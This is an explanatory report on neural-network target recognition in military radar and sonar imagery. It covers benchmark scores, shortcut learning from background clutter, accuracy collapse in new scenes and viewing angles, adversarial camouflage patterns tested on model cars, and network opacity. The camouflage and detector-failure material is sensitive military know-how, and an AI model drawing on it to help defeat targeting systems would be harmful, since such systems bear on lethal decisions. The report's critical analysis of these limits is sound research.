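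The ATRNet-STAR dataset, from China's National University of Defense Technology, contains radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to buses, trucks and special vehicles. A drone carried the radar over a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil, and the radar pointed down at four angles between 15 and 60 degrees. Eight people spent six months collecting the data. Then 14 labellers and two inspectors spent about four months on the labels, using ordinary photographs and records of where each vehicle stood. The dataset has 97,375 images. The paper gives a total of 194,324, but Shaya points out that this counts every picture twice, in two coordinate systems.

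The standard split of ATRNet-STAR randomly assigns 68,091 pictures to training and 29,284 to testing. Near-duplicates of training pictures can therefore end up in the test set, especially since the radar recorded the same view in four polarisations. Other official splits reserve certain scenes or angles for testing, and scores on those are far lower.

### The best scores

The table lists the radar scores alongside strong recent results on two other tasks. The results for finding ships come from *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), and those for picking out targets on the seabed come from *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (Moore, Hurt and Malof, 2026).

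| Task | Test data | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name ten military vehicles | MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% accuracy | Shaya |
| Name 40 civilian vehicles | ATRNet-STAR, standard split | 96.4% accuracy | Liu and colleagues |
| Box and name the same 40 vehicles | ATRNet-STAR, standard split | 95.5 mAP50 | Liu and colleagues |
| Find ships in satellite radar pictures | HRSID | 94.0 mAP50 | *SARATR-X-v2* |
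| Separate targets from clutter in sonar | Three sea areas, each held out in turn | 89.5 average precision; 92.2 F1 (another network) | Moore and colleagues |

#### Radar

An accuracy of 99.1% on MSTAR means about 29 mistakes in 3,203 pictures. Scores have been near this level for several years, so the benchmark is no longer useful for telling a good network from a better one. ATRNet-STAR is still useful for this. On its standard split, VGG16, an older convolutional network, got 88.8%, while SARATR-X, a network pretrained on radar pictures, got 96.4%. SARATR-X made about two-thirds fewer errors, though part of the score comes from cues other than the vehicle. Newer designs don't always score higher. A vision transformer, which applies the design behind language models to pictures, got only 76.4%.

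*SARATR-X-v2* reports higher figures, 98.7% on MSTAR and 98.4% on ATRNet-STAR, but they can't be ranked against the 96.4% because they come from a different kind of test. The researchers froze the network and trained only a simple final layer on a few labelled pictures of each type.

The more useful result in that work is 93.4% accuracy from a single labelled picture of each MSTAR vehicle, compared with 71.7% for the same network after a more ordinary kind of pretraining. In both kinds of pretraining, the software hid patches of unlabelled radar pictures and the network learned to fill them in. In the ordinary version, the network predicts the hidden pixel values. Each value is the true strength of the reflection multiplied by a random factor, which produces the graininess known as speckle, so even a network that predicts the true reflection perfectly will have some error. In the new version,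 the network mainly predicts the contrast between neighbouring regions. Averaging over a region reduces the speckle, and taking the contrast cancels any brightness the two regions share.

This is good news for armed forces that have many recordings and few labels. The roughly 320,000 pretraining pictures included unlabeled pictures of the same vehicles from MSTAR itself, so the result doesn't show that one picture is enough to recognize a new enemy vehicle.

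Detecting vehicles in ATRNet-STAR is much easier than searching a valley, because each picture is a 128 by 128 pixel cut-out that already contains a labelled vehicle. At the stated resolution, it covers very roughly 15 to 20 metres of ground. In ship detection, which uses larger scenes, *SARATR-X-v2* came within 0.2 points of the best published result. On SARDet-100K, a set of around 100,000 radar pictures, it beat the previous best by 2.2 points at mAP50 and 7.3 points at mAP75, so most of the gain is in placing the box more exactly. That added precision might help someone choosing an aim point but would make little difference to an analyst who only needs to know where to look.

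#### Sonar

The sonar result is in one way the most convincing of the set, because Moore and colleagues always tested the network on a sea area it had not been trained on. They started with 500,000 patches of sonar images from three areas. Two small networks from earlier studies, trained in the same way, reached average precisions of only 55 and 57. Sonar researchers had preferred small networks because they had little data and feared that large ones would memorise it.

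The improvement depended on earlier training as well as size. Versions of one design with 24, 43 and 58 million weights all scored between 54 and 57 when they started from random weights. When they started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary labelled photographs, they scored 68, 74 and 74. Further measures against memorising, such as switching off parts of the network at random during training, raised scores to about 80 and 83. Training first on photographs worked better than training first on radar or ultrasound images. Moore and colleagues suspect this is because ImageNet is so much larger and more varied.

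The headline figures of 89.5 and 92.2 are higher than a navy should expect, because the researchers picked the training settings by the average score over the same three areas they used as test sets. They picked the settings for the small networks the same way, so the gap between old and new is more trustworthy than either figure.

They also thinned out the harmless patches, leaving about 30 for every 7 targets. Their validation set, which they used to monitor training, had 159 harmless patches per target. As on the road, this ratio greatly affects precision. If precision and recall are both 92% at the first ratio, the network raises a false alarm on about 1.9% of harmless patches. At the second ratio, the same network and threshold produce around three false alarms for every target found, and precision drops to about 24%. The network may still save a lot of work, but Moore and colleagues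 did not measure the saving, because they compared their networks only with other networks, not with sonar operators.

### The Finnish mine pictures

Mine hunting is slow work for specialised units, which usually begin by sweeping a wide area with sonar (Vasankari, Borzyszkowski and colleagues, *Deep Mix*, 2025). A Finnish project tried to automate the next step, classifying the objects on the seabed, using data a navy already had. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a doctoral dissertation by a former naval officer, describes the project in detail.

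The Finnish Navy supplied 1,299 sonar pictures from the Baltic, labelled as mines, mine-like contacts, rocks or wrecks. The researchers trained several networks and two older kinds of classifier, and tested each over ten rounds, using a different tenth of the pictures each time. The best result came from combining three classifiers, with a further network setting the weight given to each one's answer. Even after the researchers merged mines with mine-like contacts, as operators do in practice, this combination classified only 73.3% of the pictures correctly. Vasankari judged this too unreliable for operational use.

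Other sonar studies have reported much higher accuracy. *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists results of 93% to 97% on other collections. Vasankari blames the data for the difference. There were few images, the system that produced them had already processed them and reduced their resolution, and the recorded positions of the objects were imprecise. Operators had examined and labelled these contacts as part of their normal work, but nobody had designed the navy's systems to keep that work in a form that could train a network. The explanation is plausible, but the project didn't test it by training the same networks on better recordings from the same waters, and objects may be harder to identify on the cluttered Baltic seabed.

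Shortages of usable training data are common. Svenmarck and colleagues observe that armed forces are often good at recording data for debriefings, but this does not guarantee that a neural network can learn from it. They describe a similar shortage in cyber defence, where recordings of network traffic are sensitive and someone has to establish which parts were an attack. On a visit to Ukraine, Vasankari found that drone pilots' stations could save video, but he was told that nobody made coordinated use of it afterwards. He calls his analysis of this subject largely speculative because companies were reluctant to discuss it.

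### What the successful tasks have in common

The tasks with high scores have plenty of labelled examples. On a smaller ATRNet-STAR test that adds the MSTAR vehicles, with 18,071 training pictures for 50 types, the best accuracy was 85.2%, compared with 96.4% on the larger test. Some of that drop may come from the ten extra types. But accuracy also fell by roughly the same number of points each time Liu and colleagues halved the training set. An army may therefore have to double its collection of labelled pictures for every few points of accuracy it wants to gain.

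Most ATRNet-STAR flights also took place in stable conditions, between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., with light wind and no rain, and the team kept the vehicles apart from one another. Radio signals can be just as convenient to collect, because engineers can transmit a known signal and record it with its label, though they can't do this with an enemy transmitter they have never heard.

Finally, the answers on these tests are easy to check, because a picture either shows a T-72 or doesn't. Much of the work headquarters want from language models has no single correct answer, since two good summaries of the same intelligence report can differ in every sentence. Vasankari notes that developers measure language models on many civilian benchmarks, but the armed forces have no shared ones of their own. As a result, there is no military text score comparable to those for radar and sonar. He also warns against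 trusting exam-style tests, citing medical benchmarks on which models gave the right answer even after researchers removed the picture the question was about.

Models that combine language with radar images are also at an early stage, and *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) presents its work as a first step. In early tests, Shaya took two networks trained to match images with text and ran them on MSTAR without adjusting their weights. They did much worse than networks trained for the task.

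Tactical planning is difficult to score in the same way. Vasankari trained networks by reinforcement learning to command three ships against three others in a simplified Baltic. One method, which mostly sailed straight at the enemy, won 33.9% of its fights, lost 11.7% and drew the rest. A second method won less often, but its ships survived better and used the islands for cover. Vasankari considered its tactics sounder, though counting only victories would favor the first method. A NATO research group that he belonged to reviewed 20 studies of reinforcement learning for military decision support. Nearly all used their own simulator, so their scores can't be compared, and none had tested its results in the real world.

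### What a score leaves out about war

Every picture in the standard MSTAR test contains one of ten known vehicle types. The network never has to recognize an empty field or an unknown type of vehicle, although a drone over a front line would routinely encounter both. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Confusing a T-62 with a T-72 lowers the score as much as confusing a tank with a bulldozer, although the second mistake would matter more to a commander.

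A benchmark's test set is fixed, so the published score doesn't reflect later changes in how an enemy's vehicles look. The score also doesn't measure the time an operator spends on false alarms, or what the operator would have found without the network.

Benchmarks are also too small to establish very low error rates. If a network makes no mistakes on n independent pictures, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With a perfect result on MSTAR's 3,203 test pictures, the true error rate could still be up to about one in a thousand. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 pictures without a mistake. The pictures would also have to be independent samples of the conditions in which soldiers will use the network. MSTAR's pictures don't meet this requirement because they are repeated views of ten vehicles, mostly on the same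 grass.

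## Tests that change the scene, the viewing angle or the target

According to a popular story, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks half hidden in a wood. The network passed a test on photographs held back from training, then failed on a new batch. Someone noticed that the photographer had taken all the original pictures with tanks on a sunny day and all those without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

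No known source supports this story. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, traces many versions of it. The earliest in print is in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who call it a "legend". The versions differ on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and on which pictures were taken in sunshine. In one version, the pictures with tanks could be identified by a difference in film development. One man remembers hearing the story in 1984 about pigeons.

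The story may have grown out of a real project. In 1962 and 1963, engineers at Philco-Ford built a small layered network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. One of them, Laveen Kanal, later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The forum post *machine learning and unintended consequences* reproduces an email in which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin claimed to have started the story. He said that after a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, he had suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. It was a good question, but there is no record that anyone tested it, and the post suggests that people retold it until it was taken for a finding.

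The essay also argues that modern networks would be unlikely to make this mistake, because engineers now usually even out the brightness of pictures, vary them at random during training, and start from weights already trained on a large and varied photo collection. It adds that biased datasets don't seem to be a particularly serious or common problem in practice. Radar recognition doesn't fit that last claim well, because researchers there have taken all three precautions and still found that the background reveals much about the correct label.

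### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Its smallest example is a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes.

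Nothing in training discourages a network from relying on the background. Suppose a network has two clues for telling tanks from lorries. The outline is right 90% of the time, since hedges hide some of it, and the ground is right 98% of the time, since the army happened to park its tanks on wet grass. The lowest possible cross-entropy error is 0.33 using only the outline and 0.10 using only the ground, so training favours the ground. If the two clues are independent, the best network uses both, giving odds of 9 to 1 for the outline and 49 to 1 for the ground. If a tank is then parked on dry soil, where the lorries used to stand, the outline still favours "tank" by 9 to 1, but the ground favours "lorry" by 49 to 1, so the network's confidence in "tank" is about 16%.

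A test set from the same collection can't reveal this, because the tanks in it also stand on wet grass. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scans, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. People also recognise an object faster where they expect it, but they lose much less accuracy when the context is missing.

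### What the ground gives away

Radar engineers have known for more than 20 years that MSTAR, the benchmark of ten military vehicles, offers a shortcut of this kind. Shaya reviews the history. In 2004 and 2005, Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods scored high by using clutter, the radar echoes from the ground around the vehicle, which training and test pictures share. Zhou and colleagues later trained a network on clutter alone, and it named over 40% of the vehicles correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Belloni and colleagues blanked out parts of a trained network's test pictures. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 27% without the vehicle and to 33% without the clutter. Heiligers and Huizing mapped the pixels that influenced a network's answers and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles.

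*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) estimates the clutter's share of the decision using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. The Shapley value of a region is the average amount it adds to the correct label's score, taken over every order in which the regions could be revealed. Suppose the score is 0 with everything blanked out, 6 with only the vehicle visible, 4 with only the clutter visible and 12 with both. The vehicle adds 6 if it is revealed first and 8 if it is revealed second, an average of 7. The clutter adds 4 if first and 6 if second, an average of 5, or 42% of the total.

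Li and colleagues split each picture into vehicle, shadow and clutter, and measured how much each part contributed to the decisions of eight networks. Clutter contributed between 27% and 50%, and the network that relied on it most also had the highest test accuracy. One reason the networks could use clutter is that the vehicle's brightness relative to the ground differs between vehicle types, and the test set has the same differences. The grass may have been taller or wetter when the radar recorded some of the vehicles. When the researchers evened out the brightness differences, clutter contributed less, but large networks still learned its texture.

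#### Shaya's masks

Shaya asked whether newer data and newer networks had removed the problem. The main network was ConvNeXt-Small, a recent convolutional design that started from weights trained on ordinary photographs. Shaya placed a square over the vehicle and trained separate networks on four kinds of input:

- the whole picture;
- the background only, with every pixel inside the square set to zero;
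- the vehicle only, with every pixel outside the square set to zero;
- the position of the square, with no radar data at all.

The square was the same size for every vehicle in a test, so it couldn't show how big the vehicle was. The last input checks whether the vehicle's position in the picture reveals its type. Shaya repeated each experiment three times from different random starting points and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Familiar scenes" are held-out pictures from the places where the network trained.

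| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, standard split | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 99.1 | 90.8 | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Position of the square | – | 5.2 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Guessing | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the MSTAR test, a square covered the central 96 by 96 pixels of a picture 128 pixels wide, and a network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time from the remaining frame, which was 16 pixels thick. With a smaller square of 64 by 64 pixels, accuracy was 74.9%, so the clue is spread over the ground and not concentrated next to the vehicle. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch scored 61.8% on the thin frame, so the effect doesn't depend on one large design.

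The 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR is 25 times the rate of guessing, even though the dataset was supposed to be better in this respect because the drone recorded its vehicles in five kinds of place. The random standard split probably contributes, since the same vehicle on the same patch of ground can appear in both training and testing.

Because Shaya trained a new network for each kind of input, 73.3% measures how much the ground reveals about the vehicle type. It doesn't mean that a network trained on whole pictures relies on the ground for three-quarters of its answer. Li and colleagues and Belloni and colleagues examined networks trained on whole pictures, so their results are better evidence that such networks use the clutter. Shaya's vehicle-only results also show that a network can score high on familiar ground using the vehicle alone.

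### New scenes

In the official scene-change test, networks train on images of vehicles parked on sandstone and bare soil, then identify the same 40 types in a city, a factory and woodland. The accuracy of Shaya's network fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. The background-only network fell from 75.6% to 6.9%, so what it had learned about the ground was almost useless elsewhere. The vehicle-only network reached 30.8%, 8 points higher than Shaya's network, which used the whole image, so including the background reduced accuracy in the new scenes.

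Those 8 points are a small part of the 74 that the network lost. Even the vehicle-only network dropped by 64 points, so most of the loss has other causes. Liu and colleagues describe how buildings can hide part of a vehicle in their radar shadow and how nearby trees add their echoes to the vehicle's. The vehicle-only pictures also include a lot of ground. Shaya's square measured 80 by 80 pixels on this dataset and the typical vehicle's box measured 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of the square showed the vehicle's surroundings. A closer cut might have recovered more of the lost accuracy.

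The official results of Liu and colleagues agree with Shaya's. Their eight networks for ordinary radar pictures scored between 12.9% and 33.6% on new scenes. The best was HDANet, which also learns to mark out the vehicle in the picture. SARATR-X beat HDANet on the standard split, by 96.4% to 89.1%, but scored 19.5% on new scenes to HDANet's 33.6%, so an army that chose between them by standard score would have picked the one that did worse in unfamiliar places.

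#### Pretraining on radar pictures

In Shaya's tests, pretraining on radar pictures instead of ordinary photographs did not appear to make a network pay more attention to vehicles. The network tested, SARATR-X, had learned from about 180,000 radar pictures by filling in hidden patches. On whole pictures it matched ConvNeXt, scoring 99.1% on MSTAR and 91.3% on ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle removed, it beat ConvNeXt by 5.9 points on MSTAR and 4.2 points on ATRNet-STAR, so it was better at classifying pictures from the ground alone. On new scenes it scored 16.8% on whole pictures and again did better, at 26.1%, when it was shown only the vehicle.

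Shaya suggests that training a network to fill in hidden patches makes it good at terrain, since most of a radar picture is terrain. This is plausible but untested. Shaya also warns against ranking the two networks on new scenes, because the official results for those scenes put SARATR-X ahead of ConvNeXt. Differences in training can evidently reverse the order, and neither network performs well on new scenes.

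### New viewing angles

A vehicle's appearance in a radar picture depends heavily on the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar points down. ATRNet-STAR has pictures taken at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of these angles and tested each network on the angles left out. Each network was trained on 230 pictures of each vehicle type in total, so networks trained on more angles had fewer pictures from each angle.

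| Gap to the nearest training angle | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 57% | 37% to 73% |
| 30 degrees | 39% | 30% to 47% |
| 45 degrees | 26% | 22% to 30% |

Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% on held-out pictures from that same angle, so even the smallest gap between training and test angles lowered accuracy considerably. Training at more angles didn't help when the total number of pictures stayed the same, and including an angle farther from the test angle could even lower accuracy. Tested at 45 degrees, a network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0%, while one trained on pictures split between 15 and 30 degrees scored 63.9%.

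Shaya concludes that the gap between angles largely determines accuracy, but the ranges in the table are wide. Going from 30 to 45 degrees gave 71.0%, while going from 45 to 60 degrees, an equal gap, gave 41.6%. Shaya suggests this is because shadows, the strongest reflections and layover all change fastest at steep angles. Layover is the shift of a vehicle's top towards the radar in the image, which happens because the radar places echoes by distance and those from the roof arrive early. On flat ground, a vehicle 3 metres high has a layover of 0.8 metres at 15 degrees, 1.7 at 30, 3.0 at 45 and 5.2 at 60, which fits the explanation. Its shadow doesn't fit, because it shrinks from 11.2 metres to 5.2, 3.0 and 1.7 at the same angles, and by far the largest change is between the two shallowest.

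The direction a vehicle faces matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues trained networks on pictures covering one-sixth of the full circle of viewing angles and tested them on the rest. The best network scored 29.0%. Changes to the radar itself did far less harm. The best network scored 89.2% after a change of frequency band and 84.6% after a change of polarisation. Liu and colleagues report finding no good method for handling changes of scene and angle.

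#### When only some vehicles are missing

An army can photograph its own vehicles from every side but may have only a few pictures of the enemy's newest one. Shaya imitated this imbalance with training pictures of 30 vehicle types at two angles and of the other 10 types at only one. The test used pictures at the angle those 10 types lacked in training.

With a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on the 10 incomplete types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when all 40 types lacked pictures at the test angle. Having a complete set of pictures for the other types therefore lowered accuracy on the incomplete ones. At a gap of 30 degrees, accuracy fell from 41.0% to 28.7%, and at 15 degrees it barely changed.

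During training, every picture taken at the second angle showed one of the 30 complete types, so the network learned another shortcut, treating the look of that angle as evidence for those types. At the 45-degree gap, it assigned 89.5% of the pictures of incomplete types to complete ones. It named the complete types correctly 69% of the time at that angle, so a test on those types alone might miss the problem. For an army with the collection described above, the likely error is to label an enemy vehicle as one of its own.

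Shaya calls these wrong answers "confident", but the paper reports no confidence scores, so a low score might have warned the operator in some cases. Shaya proposes a safeguard that doesn't depend on these scores. The radar operator always knows the angle of the picture, so software can look up the nearest training angle for each candidate vehicle and pass the picture to an analyst when the gap is large.

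This work is a preprint by a single author, who discloses using an AI assistant for the code and the draft. Other researchers have not yet repeated the background tests on ATRNet-STAR or the missing-vehicle experiment. In its favour, the code is public, the repeated runs agree closely, and the results overlap with earlier ones wherever the two can be compared. A larger limitation is that all 40 vehicles in the scene and angle tests are civilian. Many of them are similar cars, and a network might be better at telling a tank from a lorry in a new place. MSTAR can't be used to check this, because most of its public pictures of tanks come from one field.

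### Deliberate deception

In the tests described so far, nobody was trying to fool the network. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a network answer wrongly. Often a person would hardly notice the change or would think it irrelevant.

A single neuron shows why this is possible. Suppose it receives 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and each of its weights is either 0.01 or −0.01. Random noise that shifts every pixel up or down by 0.01 mostly cancels out and typically changes the neuron's weighted sum by about 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction for each pixel so that every shift moves the sum the same way. The sum then changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, a hundred times as much, though the picture looks no noisier. A network that works well despite noise from a poor sensor may therefore still be easy to deceive.

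Nobody can adjust single pixels in an enemy's camera, so the military version is a pattern on the vehicle itself. It has to work in changing light and from many directions. Published tests mostly use scale models:

- *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) put a pattern on a 1:18 model car and photographed it at various angles and distances. It defeated the detectors in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the family of network. That was less than in simulation, because the simulated scenes didn't match the real ones exactly.
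- *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) filmed a 1:20 model through a full turn, which gave about 840 frames. The researchers had designed the pattern against one detector and used the film to test others, and it beat the rival patterns.
- *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used 3D-printed models 18 centimetres long, with real scenes projected onto them. The detector missed the vehicle in every test picture. The number of pictures was small, however, and a perfect result on 20 pictures, say, would be compatible with a true success rate of about 85%.

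*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested patterns in simulation at angles from ground level up to 60 degrees and found that they fooled detectors better from above. From the side, a detector can still see the tyres, which carry no pattern and are a strong clue. The stronger effect from above is a problem for drones, which often look down steeply. *R-PGA* (2026) also varied distance and weather, using stickers on a 1:24 toy car.

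Distance should make fine patterns less effective. If a vehicle 5 metres long spans 25 pixels, each pixel averages 20 centimetres of paint, and any smaller detail disappears. A full-size vehicle also collects mud, and its crew may not know which network the enemy is using. However, the pattern in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* still worked in simulation when the researchers moved it from the SUV they had designed it for to a sports car and a minibus. These tests make battlefield deception plausible, but they are weak evidence for any particular success rate against a real tank, because all the physical tests used model cars in conditions the researchers controlled.

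### How far the remedies go

#### More varied training data

The obvious response to most of these failures is to collect pictures from more places, and there is some evidence that this helps. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a study involving the US Army Research Laboratory, tested detectors that were trained in one area and had to find vehicles in another. It used image-generating networks to reduce the difference between pictures from the two areas. Average precision improved by 4% to 23% over detectors trained only on the first area. The method requires pictures from the new area, though with less detailed labels than usual. An army can collect these pictures once its drones are flying there, but it won't have them on the first day.

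A change of dataset doesn't always ruin a classifier either. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* cites a 2011 study in which a car recogniser, a trained classifier but not a neural network, fell from 57% to 36% when Torralba and Efros moved it from one photo collection to another. That is a serious loss, but the recogniser was still far from useless.

Simply adding more data is less promising. Geirhos and colleagues argue that shortcuts don't disappear when a dataset grows by several orders of magnitude, because the same associations persist. Liu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt network on 24,361 pictures taken at 15 degrees, about three times as many as Shaya used at that angle. Their network scored 63.2% at 30 degrees, compared with Shaya's 54.6%, but 21.3% at 60 degrees, compared with Shaya's 22.4%. The comparison is rough because the training procedures differed, but it suggests that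 an army should use its next flight to collect pictures at a missing angle rather than more at an angle it already has.

#### Training on the vehicle alone

Another remedy is to cut away the background before training. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, tried this on MSTAR with two convolutional networks. They kept a central square 40, 64, 88 or 128 pixels wide, and accuracy fell each time a larger square included more ground. Shaya found almost no difference on MSTAR between whole pictures and vehicles alone, perhaps because the newer network already scored almost perfectly. The 8-point gain on new scenes is better evidence that the method helps.

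Cutting out a vehicle is harder in the field than in a laboratory. Shaya took each vehicle's position from the dataset's labels, but a drone has to find the vehicle first. Dong and colleagues warn that separating a vehicle from the ground can lose details of the vehicle, and that cropping to a fixed square requires knowing its size. Researchers have therefore built networks that learn to separate vehicle from ground themselves. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) introduced HDANet, and *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) presents a later design that needs no hand-marked outlines. But HDANet, which has the best official result on new scenes, was right only 33.6% of the time.

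#### Several sensors

A pattern designed to fool a camera won't necessarily fool a radar or a heat sensor, so combining these sensors should make deception harder. Combining them helps less when the location changes, because such changes affect each sensor in its own way. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) notes that infrared pictures depend less on daylight but still differ substantially from one drone dataset to the next. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes radar pictures as highly sensitive to the sensor, the resolution and the viewing angle. Different sensors can also make mistakes at the same time, as when woodland hides a lorry from a camera and clutters its radar picture.

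#### Defences against deception

Engineers can add correctly labelled deceptive pictures to the training set, which is known as adversarial training. In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, the attack still succeeded 75.6% of the time against a detector with this defence. Adversarial training prepares a network for the kinds of attack its designers thought of, but an enemy can look for a different kind.

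Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. The best-known, randomised smoothing, has the network classify many copies of a picture with random noise added, and takes the majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the leading answer wins a share p of the copies, then no change to the picture smaller than R can alter the majority, where

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1, so the guarantee covers that. Turning two is a change of 1.41, which it doesn't cover. A painted vehicle that fills 40 by 40 pixels and alters each by 0.3 makes a change of 12, ten times too large. The guarantee also promises only that the answer stays the same, and a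 wrong answer can be stable too. Such proofs are useful against small digital tampering but say little about paint.

#### People are fooled too

Armies have long used camouflage to hide vehicles from people, so a detector that it sometimes defeats can still be useful. A commander would want to know whether the detector fails more often than an analyst, and on which pictures. An analyst checking the video would probably spot many of the painted cars, since many of the patterns don't hide a car's shape from a person. That guess doesn't extend to radar, where a trained analyst might also struggle to identify a lorry between trees from a grainy cut-out of 128 by 128 pixels. Shaya and Liu and colleagues compared networks only with other networks, not with analysts.

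## What makes a neural network opaque, and what explanation tools reveal

Shaya trained new networks on pictures with the vehicle removed to measure how much a network could learn about the vehicle from the ground alone. A unit that receives a single alarm from a finished network wants to know only why that network called that object a tank. Often nobody can explain it, and the remedy depends on what prevents an explanation.

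### Kinds of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell named three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and scale and complexity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) mentions COMPAS as a case of secrecy. American courts use this program to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. Its owner keeps the details private, though its documentation suggests that a person could understand them. An army faces the same obstacle when a contractor withholds a network's weights and training data, but the contract can require their disclosure. Courses help officers who lack technical skill. Neither disclosure nor courses solve the problem of scale and complexity, which prevent even the contractor's own engineers from understanding the network.

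Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who lacks the relevant knowledge. Under "shallow" opacity, only the users or the people affected don't know why the system gave its answer, and the institution that runs it could find out. One of Müller's examples of an output that may reach people without reasons is "Target identified and engaged". Under "standard" opacity, the experts don't know either, even after they have done their research. "Deep" opacity covers questions that no expert could settle, such as what future methods might extract from a set of data. An army that gives its drone footage to a contractor therefore can't know everything the footage might reveal.

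Anders Søgaard, whose distinction Doboszewski and Elder also summarise, separates the question of why a network's input led to its output from the question of why training produced its weights. Suppose an army trains a network on pictures of its tanks parked on wet grass, and the network then classifies a lorry on wet grass as a tank. The answer to the first question may be that the grass affected the output more than the lorry's outline did. The answer to the second is that the training pictures showed tanks on wet grass, which nobody can learn from the lorry's picture alone. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, imagine a military robot that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know what in the picture caused the mistake, and also what in the training caused it, because the cause in training may suggest where the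 robot will repeat the mistake.

An opaque method can still be reliable. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers may trust a neural network to reconstruct images of black holes without understanding how it works, if other methods check the results independently. That condition is much easier to meet in astronomy, where several teams can process the same recording for months, than in a headquarters where staff have ten minutes to decide.

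### Every weight visible, no explanation

A very small network is enough to show that access to the weights doesn't amount to an explanation. Take a picture of four grey pixels, with p₁ and p₂ in the top row and p₃ and p₄ in the bottom row. Two neurons look at it, and the network adds their outputs:

f(p₁ + p₂ − p₃ − p₄) + f(p₃ + p₄ − p₁ − p₂)

As before, f turns negative totals into zero. If the top pixels are 0.9 and the bottom ones are 0.1, the output is 1.6. Swapping the rows gives 1.6 again, and setting all four pixels to 0.5 gives zero.

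Every weight in this network is visible, and each is either 1 or −1. But no single weight shows how the top-left pixel affects the output, because brightening that pixel raises the output for the first picture and lowers it for the second. A person has to work out that the two neurons together measure the contrast between the rows. Knowing this still isn't enough to tell whether the contrast in a real picture comes from a turret or a hedge.

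In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues examined six networks that recognise military vehicles in radar images. The largest has 134,308,810 weights, which would take more than four years to read aloud at one per second without stopping. The smallest has 352,666, which would take about four days, and the reader would still not understand how the network recognises a vehicle. Sheh and Monteath accept that a printout of all weights and activations is, in a sense, a true account of the decision, but say that for anything but trivial problems it is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful.

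### How a saliency map works

Most explanation tools for images therefore attempt only attribution, which divides one answer among the parts of the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts this with interpretability, which is how well a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. A library of target signatures is quite interpretable in this sense. A saliency map is an attribution and doesn't make the network itself any simpler.

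Software computes the basic kind of map in three steps:

1. It runs the picture through the network and takes the score for "tank" before softmax.
2. It works backwards through the layers, as in training, but continues to the pixels and leaves the weights alone. This gives each pixel's derivative, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.
3. It drops the minus signs and displays the numbers as a picture, so that the pixels to which the score is most sensitive look brightest.

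For the four-pixel picture with the bright top row, the derivatives are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the map is evenly bright. A user would learn that all four pixels matter but would learn nothing about contrast.

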